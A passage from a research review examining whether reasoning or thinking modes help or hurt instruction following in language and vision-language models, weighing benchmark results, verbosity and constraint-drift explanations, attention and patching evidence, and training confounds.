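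Adding a constraint may still make every answer harder to get right. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.1 for correctness under an ordinary system message and 52.4 under constrained ones, and the other models also lost accuracy. Yeo and Kim call this a "constraint tax". Its size is uncertain because GPT-5-mini, which gave these scores, is a strict judge of correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same constrained Opus answers 75.9, but the comparison of judges doesn't include answers under the ordinary system message.

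Wang, Ping and colleagues found a similar effect in captions. When they kept the content constraints the same but made the format stricter, from plain text to tables to JSON, the models met fewer of the content constraints at each step. A thinking model might therefore do better on a joint score because it handles the format more easily, reads the image better, or both.

### Opposite effects in GPT and Claude models

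Yeo and Kim turned thinking on and off in four proprietary models from the GPT-5.4 and Claude families. For the GPT-5.4 models, thinking raised the joint score in nearly every category. For the Claude models, it often lowered the score, most noticeably when the user's message conflicted with the system message. They show the size of these changes in a chart and describe only the direction in the text.

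These comparisons are better evidence about reasoning itself than comparisons of separately trained variants, because each uses one model in two modes. They also provide the clearest multimodal case of thinking making a model worse at an instruction-following test. But the joint score falls whether a model breaks more constraints or answers more questions incorrectly. Without separate figures for compliance and correctness in each mode, we can't tell which explains the Claude result.

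The conflict between instructions makes the result even harder to interpret, because a model that breaks the system message's rule may be doing exactly what the user asked. A reasoning trace lets the model work through both requests, and it might then follow the user's. That would be a mistake about which instruction takes priority, and it would be little evidence of whether reasoning makes the model fail to follow a word limit that no other instruction contradicts.

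The judge may also have affected the result. GPT-5-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as compliant on 72.1% of the prompts without a conflict, while GPT-4o rated it compliant on 80.7%. On the same prompts, GPT-5-mini ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.7 for compliance, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked Opus first. If thinking changes the style of Claude's answers, a judge that scores the new style lower could exaggerate the loss from thinking. Harsher scoring of Claude overall wouldn't explain the loss, since the same judge scored both modes. The check with other judges covered the main results but not the thinking comparison.

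The pattern is almost reversed on MIA-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 1.2 points with thinking and GPT-5 lost 0.2. The models and tasks differ, and both gaps are small, but these results are evidence against a general rule that thinking helps GPT models and hurts Claude models. Yeo and Kim suggest that the difference comes from how each family was post-trained.

### Using instructions to solve a visual problem

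Some instructions tell a model how to find the answer. For example, a user might provide the scoring rules for archery and a photograph of a target, then ask for the total score. *MOAT* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included such questions in an early test of 189 questions. Some had rules in text, and others had instructions in an image, such as a furniture assembly manual.

MOAT ran each question three times and used GPT-4o mini to mark the final answer right or wrong. It therefore measures whether a model can use an instruction, but gives little evidence of whether the answer has the requested length or format. Humans got 82.7% of the questions right, while the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 38.8%.

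Ye and colleagues tested three model families. In each, they compared a model without a reasoning prompt, the same model prompted to analyse the problem first, and its thinking counterpart.

| Model and setting | All questions | Questions with text instructions | Questions with visual instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no reasoning prompt | 37.6% | 28.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 38.4% | 27.8% | 31.9% |
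| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 36.7% | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning prompt | 27.2% | 27.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning prompt | 30.9% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 32.5% | 29.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, no reasoning prompt | 21.2% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, reasoning prompt | 20.6% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
| QvQ-72B, the thinking model built on it | 24.0% | 16.7% | 20.8% |

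In two of the three families, the thinking model did better overall than the model with no reasoning prompt. On questions with instructions to apply, it did worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Claude on text instructions.

The largest drop, from 38.9% to 25.0% for Gemini on visual instructions, involves very few questions. The published percentages are consistent with 24 questions, each asked three times. If so, Gemini Flash gave 28 correct answers out of 72 and its thinking counterpart gave 18. The whole difference could come from three or four extra questions that the thinking model missed all three times.

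Ye and colleagues had expected reasoning to help with complicated instructions. They suggest that the models missed the relevant details in the image, and that reasoning from a mistaken view of the image then led to more errors. If so, a longer trace can't help much, because it still lacks the necessary information. However, the thinking models did better at reading charts than both other settings in all three families.

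More recent models show similarly mixed results on spatial tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* compared 12 open models. Thinking lowered accuracy by at least two points for eight models on judging volume and for seven on counting visible floors. It raised accuracy by that much for only two models on each task, though it clearly helped on other tasks. These results give a reason to expect thinking to hurt on some visual constraints, such as "list only the boxes larger than the red one", but like MOAT's, they measure correct answers rather than adherence.

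### Comparisons still missing

MM-IFEval would be a natural benchmark for testing whether thinking affects how well models follow explicit constraints, but none of these studies reports scores on it for both the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* reports 54.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and 50.2% for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, but gives no score for a thinking version of either.

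The same is true of the benchmark that this paper introduces, VC-IFEval. Its 300 items have constraints that depend on the picture, such as describing only the pedestrians in a busy street. Half of a model's score is the share of constraints it meets. For the other half, a judge compares the answer with one the model gave without the image, and the model earns credit if seeing the image improved its answer. This makes it harder to score well by following the wording of an instruction while ignoring the picture. Testing models with and without thinking on VC-IFEval would show whether reasoning makes them use the image more or rely more on what they expect to be there, but the published results cover only models without a thinking mode.

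Qwen3-VL has six pairs of variants, but MIA-Bench provides the only paired adherence result for them on prompts with images. IF-VidCap includes only the largest Instruct model, and VSysBench compares thinking modes only in proprietary models. Google's Gemma 4 would allow a cleaner test because it comes in several sizes, and users can switch thinking on and off without changing the weights. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* used Gemma 4 to study cultural context, but none of the adherence tests includes it.

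The newest models in these paired tests are the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4 families, both in VSysBench. None of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or any Qwen vision-language model newer than the Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni generation. The direction of the effect has differed between model families and between benchmarks, so it may not be the same for the untested models.

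## Whether long answers and forgotten constraints explain the failures

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why a thinking model breaks a rule it could have kept. One is verbosity, where the model writes a longer answer after reasoning than the request needs, which leaves more places where it can break the rule. The other is constraint drift, where a long reasoning trace separates the constraint from the answer, so the constraint has less influence on what the model writes. Shortening the answer should help with verbosity, while reminding the model of the constraint should help with drift. The direct tests of both explanations used text-only tasks.

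### Longer answers

A longer answer is more likely to break a rule even if the chance of an error per word stays the same. If, for illustration, each word had a 0.1% chance of breaking a ban on commas, a 150-word answer would comply 86% of the time (0.999<sup>150</sup>) and a 220-word answer 80% of the time.

This argument works only for rules that apply to every word. Thinking lowered Qwen3's pass rate on the nine Precision constraints, but only four of them are of this kind: no commas, all capitals, all lowercase and a reply in a given language. The other five concern a particular part of the answer, such as its closing phrase, and 70 extra words in the middle shouldn't make those harder to follow.

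Senthil Kumar counted the words in Qwen3's IFEval answers after removing the traces.

| Model | Median, thinking off | Median, thinking on | Change in median | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 153 | 169 | +16 | +67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 172 | 163 | −9 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 173 | 171 | −2 | +14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 173 | 164 | −9 | +11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 179 | 172 | −7 | +21 |

Only the smallest model typically wrote more after thinking. At an error rate of 0.1% per word, its 16 extra words would lower its score by about 1.4 points. In the other four models, the median answer length fell slightly while the mean rose, so a minority of answers must have become much longer. Those few could still lower scores a lot, since a 2,000-word answer would avoid commas only 14% of the time. But some of them may be unfinished reasoning traces that the scoring code failed to delete, rather than long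 answers.

### Comparing answers of similar length

To see how much of the loss came from length, Senthil Kumar compared each model's answers to the same prompt with and without thinking, keeping only pairs with similar word counts. The table gives the change in pass rate, in points, when thinking is turned on.

| Pairs included | Share kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
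| All pairs | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

Keeping only pairs of answers with similar length removes roughly three quarters of the Precision loss and little of the Planning gain. This is the best evidence that verbosity explains the failures, but it doesn't show that length caused three quarters of them. Thinking affects answer length, so this matching selects the cases where thinking changed the answer least.

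Breaking a rule can also directly change an answer's length. Suppose a letter must end with a fixed phrase, and the model adds a paragraph after it. The extra paragraph breaks the rule and lengthens the answer, so matching is likely to discard the pair, even though the letter's length didn't cause the failure. If a model gives one response where the prompt asked for two, the answer is about half as long as it should be, and matching discards that pair too.

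The matched pairs also come disproportionately from models that were hurt less by thinking. At the 20% threshold, the analysis kept 49.2% of the pairs from Qwen3-14B, which had the smallest overall loss, and 36.2% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest.

The remaining loss is evidence that length isn't the whole cause. It doesn't shrink as the matching gets tighter, but the tightest comparison uses only about a thousand pairs across all three groups, so a difference of a point or two is uncertain. A cleaner experiment would be to request about 150 words in both modes and check whether thinking still led to more commas.

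### Measuring attention to the constraint

Most of the evidence for drift comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. As the model produces each token, every attention head (a small unit, with many in each layer) gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights on an instruction such as "no commas" are small, the model may be making little use of it.

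Li and colleagues turned this into a score called constraint attention. GPT-4o first picked out the parts of each prompt that stated a constraint. The researchers located the corresponding tokens, the set *C*, and averaged the weights on them:

α<sup>(l,t)</sup> = (1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>j∈C</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub><sup>(l,t)</sup>

Here *a*<sub>j</sub><sup>(l,t)</sup> is the attention weight on token *j* in layer *l*, averaged over the layer's heads, when the model writes its *t*-th token. If ten constraint tokens together receive 5% of the attention, the score is 0.005.

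For each layer, the researchers averaged α over the tokens of the answer, leaving out any reasoning. They then subtracted the average for answers written after a reasoning prompt from the average for direct answers. The difference was positive in most cases, so attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. The drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose as the answer began.

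This is what drift predicts, but the published plots cover only two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Part of the drop also occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so more text leaves less for each token. A model that spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt would give each token 1%. After a 300-token trace, each would get 0.25%. Attention to the constraint would fall by three quarters even though its tokens still got the same weight as all the others.

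The difference between good and bad outcomes is more informative, because both groups have reasoning traces. Longer traces in the bad cases could still explain the difference, but in these two models the correlation between trace length and whether reasoning helped was only 0.00 to 0.09. Something beyond dilution probably separates the two groups.

Dilution might weaken a constraint. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gave text-only models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed between the two prompts. In trained Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, the difference beyond the first layers shrank roughly as *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and the decay exponent α is about 0.55 to 0.7. When the text after the prompt is ten times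 as long, 20 to 28% of the difference remains.

Xiang also artificially increased the models' attention to the instruction. Adherence rose, but the models began to echo the instruction in their output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed attention directly. However, in multi-turn conversations, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text, so more attention to an instruction seems to help whether or not distance had weakened that attention.

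A reasoning trace can also repeat the user's rule, unlike the passages in the decay experiment, which were the same after both prompts. If the model writes "remember, no commas" just before its answer, low attention to the original rule may not matter, because a copy is nearby.

### What attention weights can't show

An attention weight shows how much a head attends to a token, but not how the model uses that token's information. Some tokens get a lot of attention but carry almost no information, which is one reason Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy.

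In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. When the model answered, its attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether or not it obeyed. On prompts where it strongly favoured the banned word, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both cases, and the mention of the banned word received 1.1% in failures and 1.2% in successes.

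On those same prompts, the instruction lowered the probability of the banned word by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures. Some gap is inevitable, because failures are by definition cases where the word stayed likely. Still, the model broke the rule in 44% of its samples when it strongly favoured the word and in 5% when it didn't, so a strong habit can override a constraint the model has just read. Because the model produced neither a reasoning trace nor a long answer, drift and verbosity can't explain these failures.

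Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took text-only problems that models had solved and added constraints that the successful solutions already met. The models then got some of the problems wrong. On maths problems, seven models paid more attention to the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

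This contradicts Li and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because Qi and colleagues counted an attempt as failed when it didn't solve the problem, whether or not it followed the constraints. Their attention score also adjusts for dilution. It takes the tokens that hold half of a head's attention, finds the share of them that belong to constraints, and divides by the constraints' share of all the text. Too much attention to the constraints may distract a model from the problem, or a model that is already stuck may attend to them more. Either way, low attention to the constraints is not a general sign of failure.

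### Forgetting under load

Drift can also be tested through behaviour, because models that lose track of constraints while doing other work should forget more when given extra work. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added questions or maths problems after 90 IFEval prompts and gave these text-only tasks to o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. With five added maths problems, the share of answers that met the constraint fell from 86–89% to 67–72%.

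Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. With one added problem, DeepSeek's pass rate on fixed closing phrases fell by 50 points, while bans on particular words held up in all three models and the comma ban held up in two. There were only six prompts of each kind, but the pattern fits drift, since the model has to follow the closing-phrase rule after writing everything else. If verbosity were the cause, the comma ban should have suffered more, because an extra task makes the answer longer and gives the model more chances to use a comma.

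Some of these failures may be misunderstandings, though. If a prompt requests an essay with a fixed closing phrase and then "additionally" poses a maths problem, a model might sensibly end the essay with the phrase and solve the problem afterwards, which the checker would count as a failure.

Mittal also tested a version that stated the constraint under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder to follow the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to 90–100%. But this version also left out the original writing task and made clear that the rule covered the whole response, so the reminder may not account for all of the increase. There is similar doubt about the gain that Fu and colleagues got on MathIF by repeating the constraint after the trace.

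Over long conversations, the pattern by type of rule reverses. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents on text-only tasks gradually stop obeying bans but keep meeting positive requirements. Each time an agent adds a required phrase, it leaves an example in the conversation that it can copy later, whereas avoiding a banned bullet point leaves no example. The proposed main cause is dilution, since by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 competes with everything in between. A thinking trace normally comes within a single turn, so this process may have little time to operate.

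A model can also break a rule it remembers. In one test in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o had to reproduce earlier instructions. It did so word for word in 61% of cases and came close in most others, yet it still failed to follow such instructions in other tasks. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) similarly argues that when models fail text-only questions with unstated constraints, they have the relevant knowledge but don't use it.

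### Traces that discuss the rule

The traces of thinking models often contain long discussions of the rules the models go on to break, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause of these failures. In one of Senthil Kumar's examples, Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of at least 150 words each to reach a 300-word minimum. The answer contained only 247 words but ended with "(Word count: 300)", so the model had not forgotten the target.

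To measure this across many prompts, Senthil Kumar divided each trace into overlapping passages. A small model trained for web search scored how relevant each passage was to the constraint, and the highest score became the trace relevance. The real constraint scored higher than a randomly chosen one in 49 of the 50 examples checked.

Traces that discussed a Planning constraint more were hardly any more likely to lead to an answer that met it. The correlation between trace relevance and passing was about 0.02 for Planning constraints, 0.15 for Neutral constraints and −0.05 for Precision constraints.

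The average scores on Planning constraints point the same way.

| Outcome | Cases | Mean trace relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only with thinking | 73 | 1.28 |
| Passed in both modes | 557 | 0.99 |
| Failed in both modes | 104 | 0.92 |
| Failed only with thinking | 39 | 2.82 |

The reasoning traces most relevant to the constraint came from the cases where thinking made the results worse. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, meaning that the model's reasoning addresses the rule but its answer doesn't follow it.

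That is good evidence against total forgetting, but the score measures only whether a passage is about the constraint, so a muddled count can score as high as a correct one. Models may also write more about constraints that are harder for them to meet, which would hide any benefit from writing about them. The result for Precision depends on the measure of text similarity, since a simpler one gave a correlation of +0.21 instead of −0.05.

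These results also don't rule out a weaker form of drift. In about half the cases, the most relevant passage was in the first third of the trace, so a rule may come up early but no longer affect the answer by the end. But if the distance between that passage and the answer were the main problem, longer traces should be associated with more failures, and on Precision constraints they were associated with slightly fewer (a correlation of +0.18).

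### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes by changing the numbers inside a model while it runs. Senthil Kumar applied it to cases where Qwen3 met a constraint in one mode and broke it in the other:

1. Run the model on the prompt in the mode that passed, and save the output of each part of each layer.
2. Run it in the mode that failed, replacing the output of one part of one layer with the saved version. Make the change only while the model reads the prompt.
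3. Let the model write its trace, if it has one, and its answer, and check the constraint again.
4. Repeat for every layer and part.

Across four model sizes, the cases were 59 failures on Planning constraints with thinking off and 156 failures on Precision constraints with thinking on. The table gives the percentage of patches after which the model met the constraint, averaged over layers. Attention and feed-forward are the two main parts of a layer.

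| Model | Planning: attention | Planning: feed-forward | Planning: whole layer | Precision: attention | Precision: feed-forward | Precision: whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

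At least one attention or feed-forward patch restored 52% of the Precision cases and 31% of the Planning cases. Senthil Kumar infers that the information needed for Precision constraints can often be recovered from how the model reads the prompt, while Planning gains depend more on the trace. If so, many Precision failures would begin before the model starts its trace, and so before it could forget the rule there.

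But the patches may have changed almost nothing. In Qwen3, the prompt is the same in both modes, and turning thinking off only adds an empty thinking block after it. A language model computes its activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so the activations over the shared text should be identical in both modes, apart from rounding. The patch covers only the length of the shorter input, which excludes the empty block, so it seems to replace each activation with a nearly identical one.

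The restored cases could then come simply from running the model again. Rana, using the same numerical precision, found that rounding differences from processing a prompt in a different batch could change the probability of the next token by up to 0.18, though usually by far less. One different token early in a trace can lead to a different answer. Rerunning the model would explain why it hardly mattered which part was patched. It could also explain the higher rate for Precision, where the failing run includes a trace and so has more text in which to diverge.

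The published procedure doesn't include a rerun without a patch, which would show how many cases recover on their own. Without that comparison, these rates don't support either verbosity or drift as an explanation for the failures.

Rana replaced the model's internal state just before its one-word answer with the state from a run without the ban, and checked that patching nothing left the output unchanged. Replacing the state in any of the first 18 of the 28 layers had almost no effect. Replacing it in the last layer raised the probability of the banned word by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. The ban therefore takes effect late in the computation, and in failures this late suppression is too weak or missing.

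### The nearest evidence from vision-language models

No comparable study has measured attention to constraints, the relevance of reasoning traces, or adherence at matched answer lengths in the thinking and non-thinking modes of a vision-language model. PatternEval comes closest to length matching by comparing answers of similar length, but it doesn't score explicit constraints.

Adding an image to the prompt also gives a constraint a smaller initial share of attention, but a reasoning trace then reduces that share proportionally less. If attention is spread evenly over 400 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, each token gets 0.2%. A 300-token trace lowers that to 0.125%, a fall of just over a third. Without the image, the same trace would lower each token's share from 1% to 0.25%, a fall of three quarters.

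*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) and *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) report that attention to the image falls during reasoning, but the model may no longer need the image by then. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, saw the same decline and deleted visual tokens during generation. This removed up to 59% of the input prompt's tokens with very little loss of performance, presumably because the model had already taken what it needed from the image. A word limit may be different, since the model needs it until the last sentence.

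A similar execution gap appears in multimodal tasks. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), vision-language models mostly gave the right procedure when asked to describe how to follow a winding path through an image, but giving that procedure back to them as an instruction did not substantially improve how well they followed the path.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and instruct models, including seven vision-language models. Thinking models expressed doubt and tested alternatives much more often. In the vision-language models, traces that tested alternatives led to correct answers only one percentage point more often than traces that didn't. Expressing doubt was associated with a correct-answer rate 16 points lower, and self-correction with a rate 20 points higher. These figures concern correct answers, so they don't show whether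 rereading a word limit in the trace helps a model keep to it.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports the closest multimodal counterpart to patching. Vision-language models read individual facts from the input correctly but chose sets or paths that broke the problem's joint constraints. Copying in internal states from clean runs could repair failed decisions, though the depth at which this worked varied between models. Those constraints were part of the puzzle rather than limits on the reply's length or format, but there too the models had the information they needed and failed to act on it.

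## Whether reasoning or training is the cause

Verbosity and constraint drift both explain the failures as effects of the reasoning trace. But thinking models are also trained differently from models that answer directly, and training can change how well a model follows constraints whether or not it writes a trace. How well an experiment can separate the effects of reasoning from those of training depends on what it holds fixed.

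| Comparison | The same in both conditions | What changes along with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompt | Weights | The wording of the prompt, and often the layout it asks for |
| Thinking toggle | Weights and the user's prompt | Which of two trained modes the model uses |
| Separate variants | Architecture and initial training | Fine-tuning data and possibly rewards |

### What a prompt or a toggle can prove

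A reasoning prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so extra training can't explain any drop in instruction following that results, but other parts of the prompt can. In the text-only study *When Thinking Fails*, Li and colleagues' reasoning prompt also asked for labels, which gave the models one more format to follow. When the researchers later added worked examples to this prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's IFEval score fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. The model had to reason in both cases, but adding the examples lowered its score about four times as much as the reasoning prompt itself had.

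A toggle also keeps the user's prompt the same, so Senthil Kumar's text-only comparison is cleaner. But the developers didn't train both modes on the same material. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, in the stage that combined Qwen3's two modes, the thinking examples were the model's own solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, from a collection that left out requests for general writing. The non-thinking examples covered a wider range, including instruction following, creative writing and role-play. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded both modes on more than 20 kinds of task, including meeting requirements on content, format and length.

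The Qwen team measured the text-only Qwen3-32B after each training stage. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages, and LengthCtrl is the team's own test of how well a model's responses match a target length.

| After this stage | IFEval, thinking | IFEval, non-thinking | Multi-IF, thinking | Multi-IF, non-thinking | LengthCtrl, thinking | LengthCtrl, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
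| Reasoning training | 73.0 | – | 61.4 | – | 62.6 | – |
| Combining the modes | 78.4 | 78.4 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| General reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 83.2 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 87.3 |

With thinking on throughout, the IFEval score rose by 12 points during training, while the final difference between the thinking and non-thinking modes is only 1.8 points. On Multi-IF, thinking was 0.6 points behind before the last training stage and 2.3 points ahead after it, so a comparison made one stage earlier would have supported the opposite conclusion. On length control, however, thinking trailed by 14.3 points before the last stage and by 13.8 after it, even though that stage rewarded meeting length requirements. This gap is more likely than the others to come from the reasoning itself.

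Scores also differ widely among text-only models that all write reasoning traces. In the same report, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.5 on IFEval, while Qwen3-4B, an eighth of its size, scored 81.9 with thinking on. The distilled model learned by imitating another model's reasoning, and Fu and colleagues found some of their largest losses in such models.

Training one model for two modes can also have side effects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a text-only study, trained a model on a mixture in which half the examples had reasoning traces. After a single pass over the mixture, the model left its trace empty on 23.6% of items when asked to think. Training on the reasoning half first and then the mixture cut this to between 0 and 1.3%, but made the model worse at following instructions. The version trained only on reasoning examples had the best accuracy and compliance.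 Switching reasoning on and off in one of the mixed models would therefore measure the effect of reasoning in a model that training for both modes had already changed.

Turning reasoning on or off in a model shows how the switch affects that model after its particular training, so it can't show how reasoning affects models in general. This fits Yeo and Kim's suggestion that post-training explains why GPT and Claude models gave different results in their multimodal toggle tests.

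### Qwen3-VL's two tracks

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a text-only study of logic problems, calls two pairs of thinking and instruct models "controlled comparisons" because the models in each pair share a base model. However, a shared base doesn't control for differences in later training. The study also used greedy decoding for the instruct models but default settings for the thinking models. In one pair, the models as named have 80 billion and 30 billion parameters, so either a name is wrong or they don't share a base.

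According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the model's thinking and non-thinking variants share an architecture, but their training diverges at the first step of post-training, supervised fine-tuning. This step used about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text-only, and only the versions of these samples used for the thinking models included written-out reasoning.

The thinking models' training also began with a set of long reasoning examples, roughly half of them with images or video. The multimodal half gave extra weight to science, mathematics and agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. The text half contained hard mathematics, code, logic and science problems. The team favoured problems that earlier models often got wrong or answered at length, and dropped visual mathematics problems that a text model could solve without the picture. They also removed wrong or repetitive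 answers and apparent guesses. None of these filters selects for examples that set word limits or ban words.

The team next used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. They used only text for this step, even though the finished models take images.

Reinforcement learning followed in two stages. The reasoning stage used about 30,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and visual puzzles, all with answers a program could check. The prompts specified the required format, so the team didn't add a separate reward for it, but they penalised responses in a different language from the prompt. Taken literally, this rule would penalise a Spanish answer to an English prompt even when the user had asked for Spanish, though such requests are probably rare among mathematics problems.

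The general stage did reward adherence to explicit requirements on content, format, length and structured output such as JSON. Its tasks included captioning, reading documents and answering questions about images. Programs checked the requirements that had clear rules, and judge models scored the rest. The team also collected prompts that tended to provoke language mixing, repetition and formatting errors, and penalised those errors heavily.

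The technical report describes both stages of reinforcement learning but doesn't specify how much of each the two variants received. Even if the amounts were equal, the variants were already behaving differently when they entered these stages, and the same reward can affect a model that writes traces differently from one that doesn't.

A gap between the variants in either direction therefore has several possible explanations. If the Thinking variant did worse on a test of word limits, the trace might have interfered with following the limit, or the science-heavy examples might have left less room in training for short, constrained answers. If it did better, the trace might have helped catch errors, or the variant might have gained more from the general stage. The Thinking variants' average lead of 1.0 points on MIA-Bench could be the net result of a three-point gain from training and a two-point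 loss from writing the trace.

Running the Thinking variant with an empty thinking block, as Lin and colleagues did with Qwen3-Omni, would partly test whether reasoning or training is the cause. If the variant kept its lead without writing any reasoning, training would be the more likely explanation. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, as with QwQ-32B, because the model may not have been trained on empty blocks.

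A difference between models can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning, as happened in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how models behave in emotional-support conversations. The researchers originally claimed that training for reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint", because o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about two points below comparable chat models. They retracted the claim after turning thinking on and off within single models, in 11 comparisons, and finding no effect. Following a word limit is a very different skill, but comparing separate models to measure the effect of reasoning on it would be the same design error.

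### Four remedies for reasoning prompts

If a remedy restores adherence without changing a model's weights, the model must have been able to comply all along. Li and colleagues tested four such remedies on text-only tasks:

- **Worked examples:** the prompt includes earlier failures that the researchers corrected by hand, with both the thinking and the answer.
- **Self-reflection:** the model reasons and answers, then checks its answer against each constraint and revises it if necessary.
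- **Choice by the model:** the model reads the instruction and says whether reasoning would help, then reasons or answers directly.
- **Choice by a classifier:** a separate model makes that decision.

The table gives the percentage of constraints met. The averages cover 13 models on IFEval and ten of those on ComplexBench.

| Method | IFEval, average | ComplexBench, average | IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B |
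|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 58.9 | 90.6 | 49.0 |
| Reasoning prompt | 58.2 | 55.0 | 90.2 | 40.7 |
| Worked examples | 49.3 | 54.7 | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| Self-reflection | 62.4 | 52.7 | 92.1 | 34.9 |
| Choice by the model | 57.5 | 58.8 | 90.4 | 45.7 |
| Choice by a classifier | 63.1 | 58.9 | 90.4 | 47.5 |

Li and colleagues compare each remedy with the reasoning prompt, and the classifier does well in that comparison. But no remedy scores higher on average than direct answers on either benchmark, so the simplest way to undo the harm was not to ask for reasoning.

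The classifier may work mainly by choosing direct answers. For each target model, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether reasoning would satisfy more constraints than a direct answer. Its validation accuracy was typically between 75% and 92%. But if reasoning helps on only a small share of prompts, a classifier that never selects reasoning will be right most of the time, and its results will match those of direct answers. For some models, there are signs that the classifier does better than this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% on IFEval with the classifier, compared with 63.6% when it always answered directly and 57.7% when it always reasoned. However, the researchers trained the classifier on half the prompts and tested it on the other half, so part of that gain could come from the test half being easier. Each target model also needs its own classifier, and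 to label the training data the researchers had to run that model both with and without reasoning.

When the models decided for themselves whether to reason, they tended to reason too often. On IFEval, three Llama models scored exactly the same as with the reasoning prompt, as they would if they had chosen to reason every time. On ComplexBench, letting the models decide recovered nearly all of the loss from reasoning.

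Self-reflection adds reasoning instead of removing it. It beat direct answers on IFEval for seven of the 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6% to 74.3%. This supports the view that reasoning can help when a model uses it to check a finished draft. But self-reflection needs a second run for every prompt, and Li and colleagues didn't try it on direct answers, so the benefit may come from the checking, whether or not the model reasoned first. Compared with the reasoning prompt alone, self-reflection lowered the IFEval scores of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by five points or more, although two models with lower scores improved. On ComplexBench, it lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models.

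Worked examples were the least reliable remedy. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score by eight points but sharply lowered the scores of most of the small models. Because the examples are long, only four fit into the IFEval prompt and three into the ComplexBench prompt. The researchers also suspect that taking the examples from particular models' outputs introduced a bias.

These results show that much of the harm from a reasoning prompt is reversible, as expected, since the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. They provide little evidence about a thinking variant, whose weights have changed.

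### Training models to follow constraints

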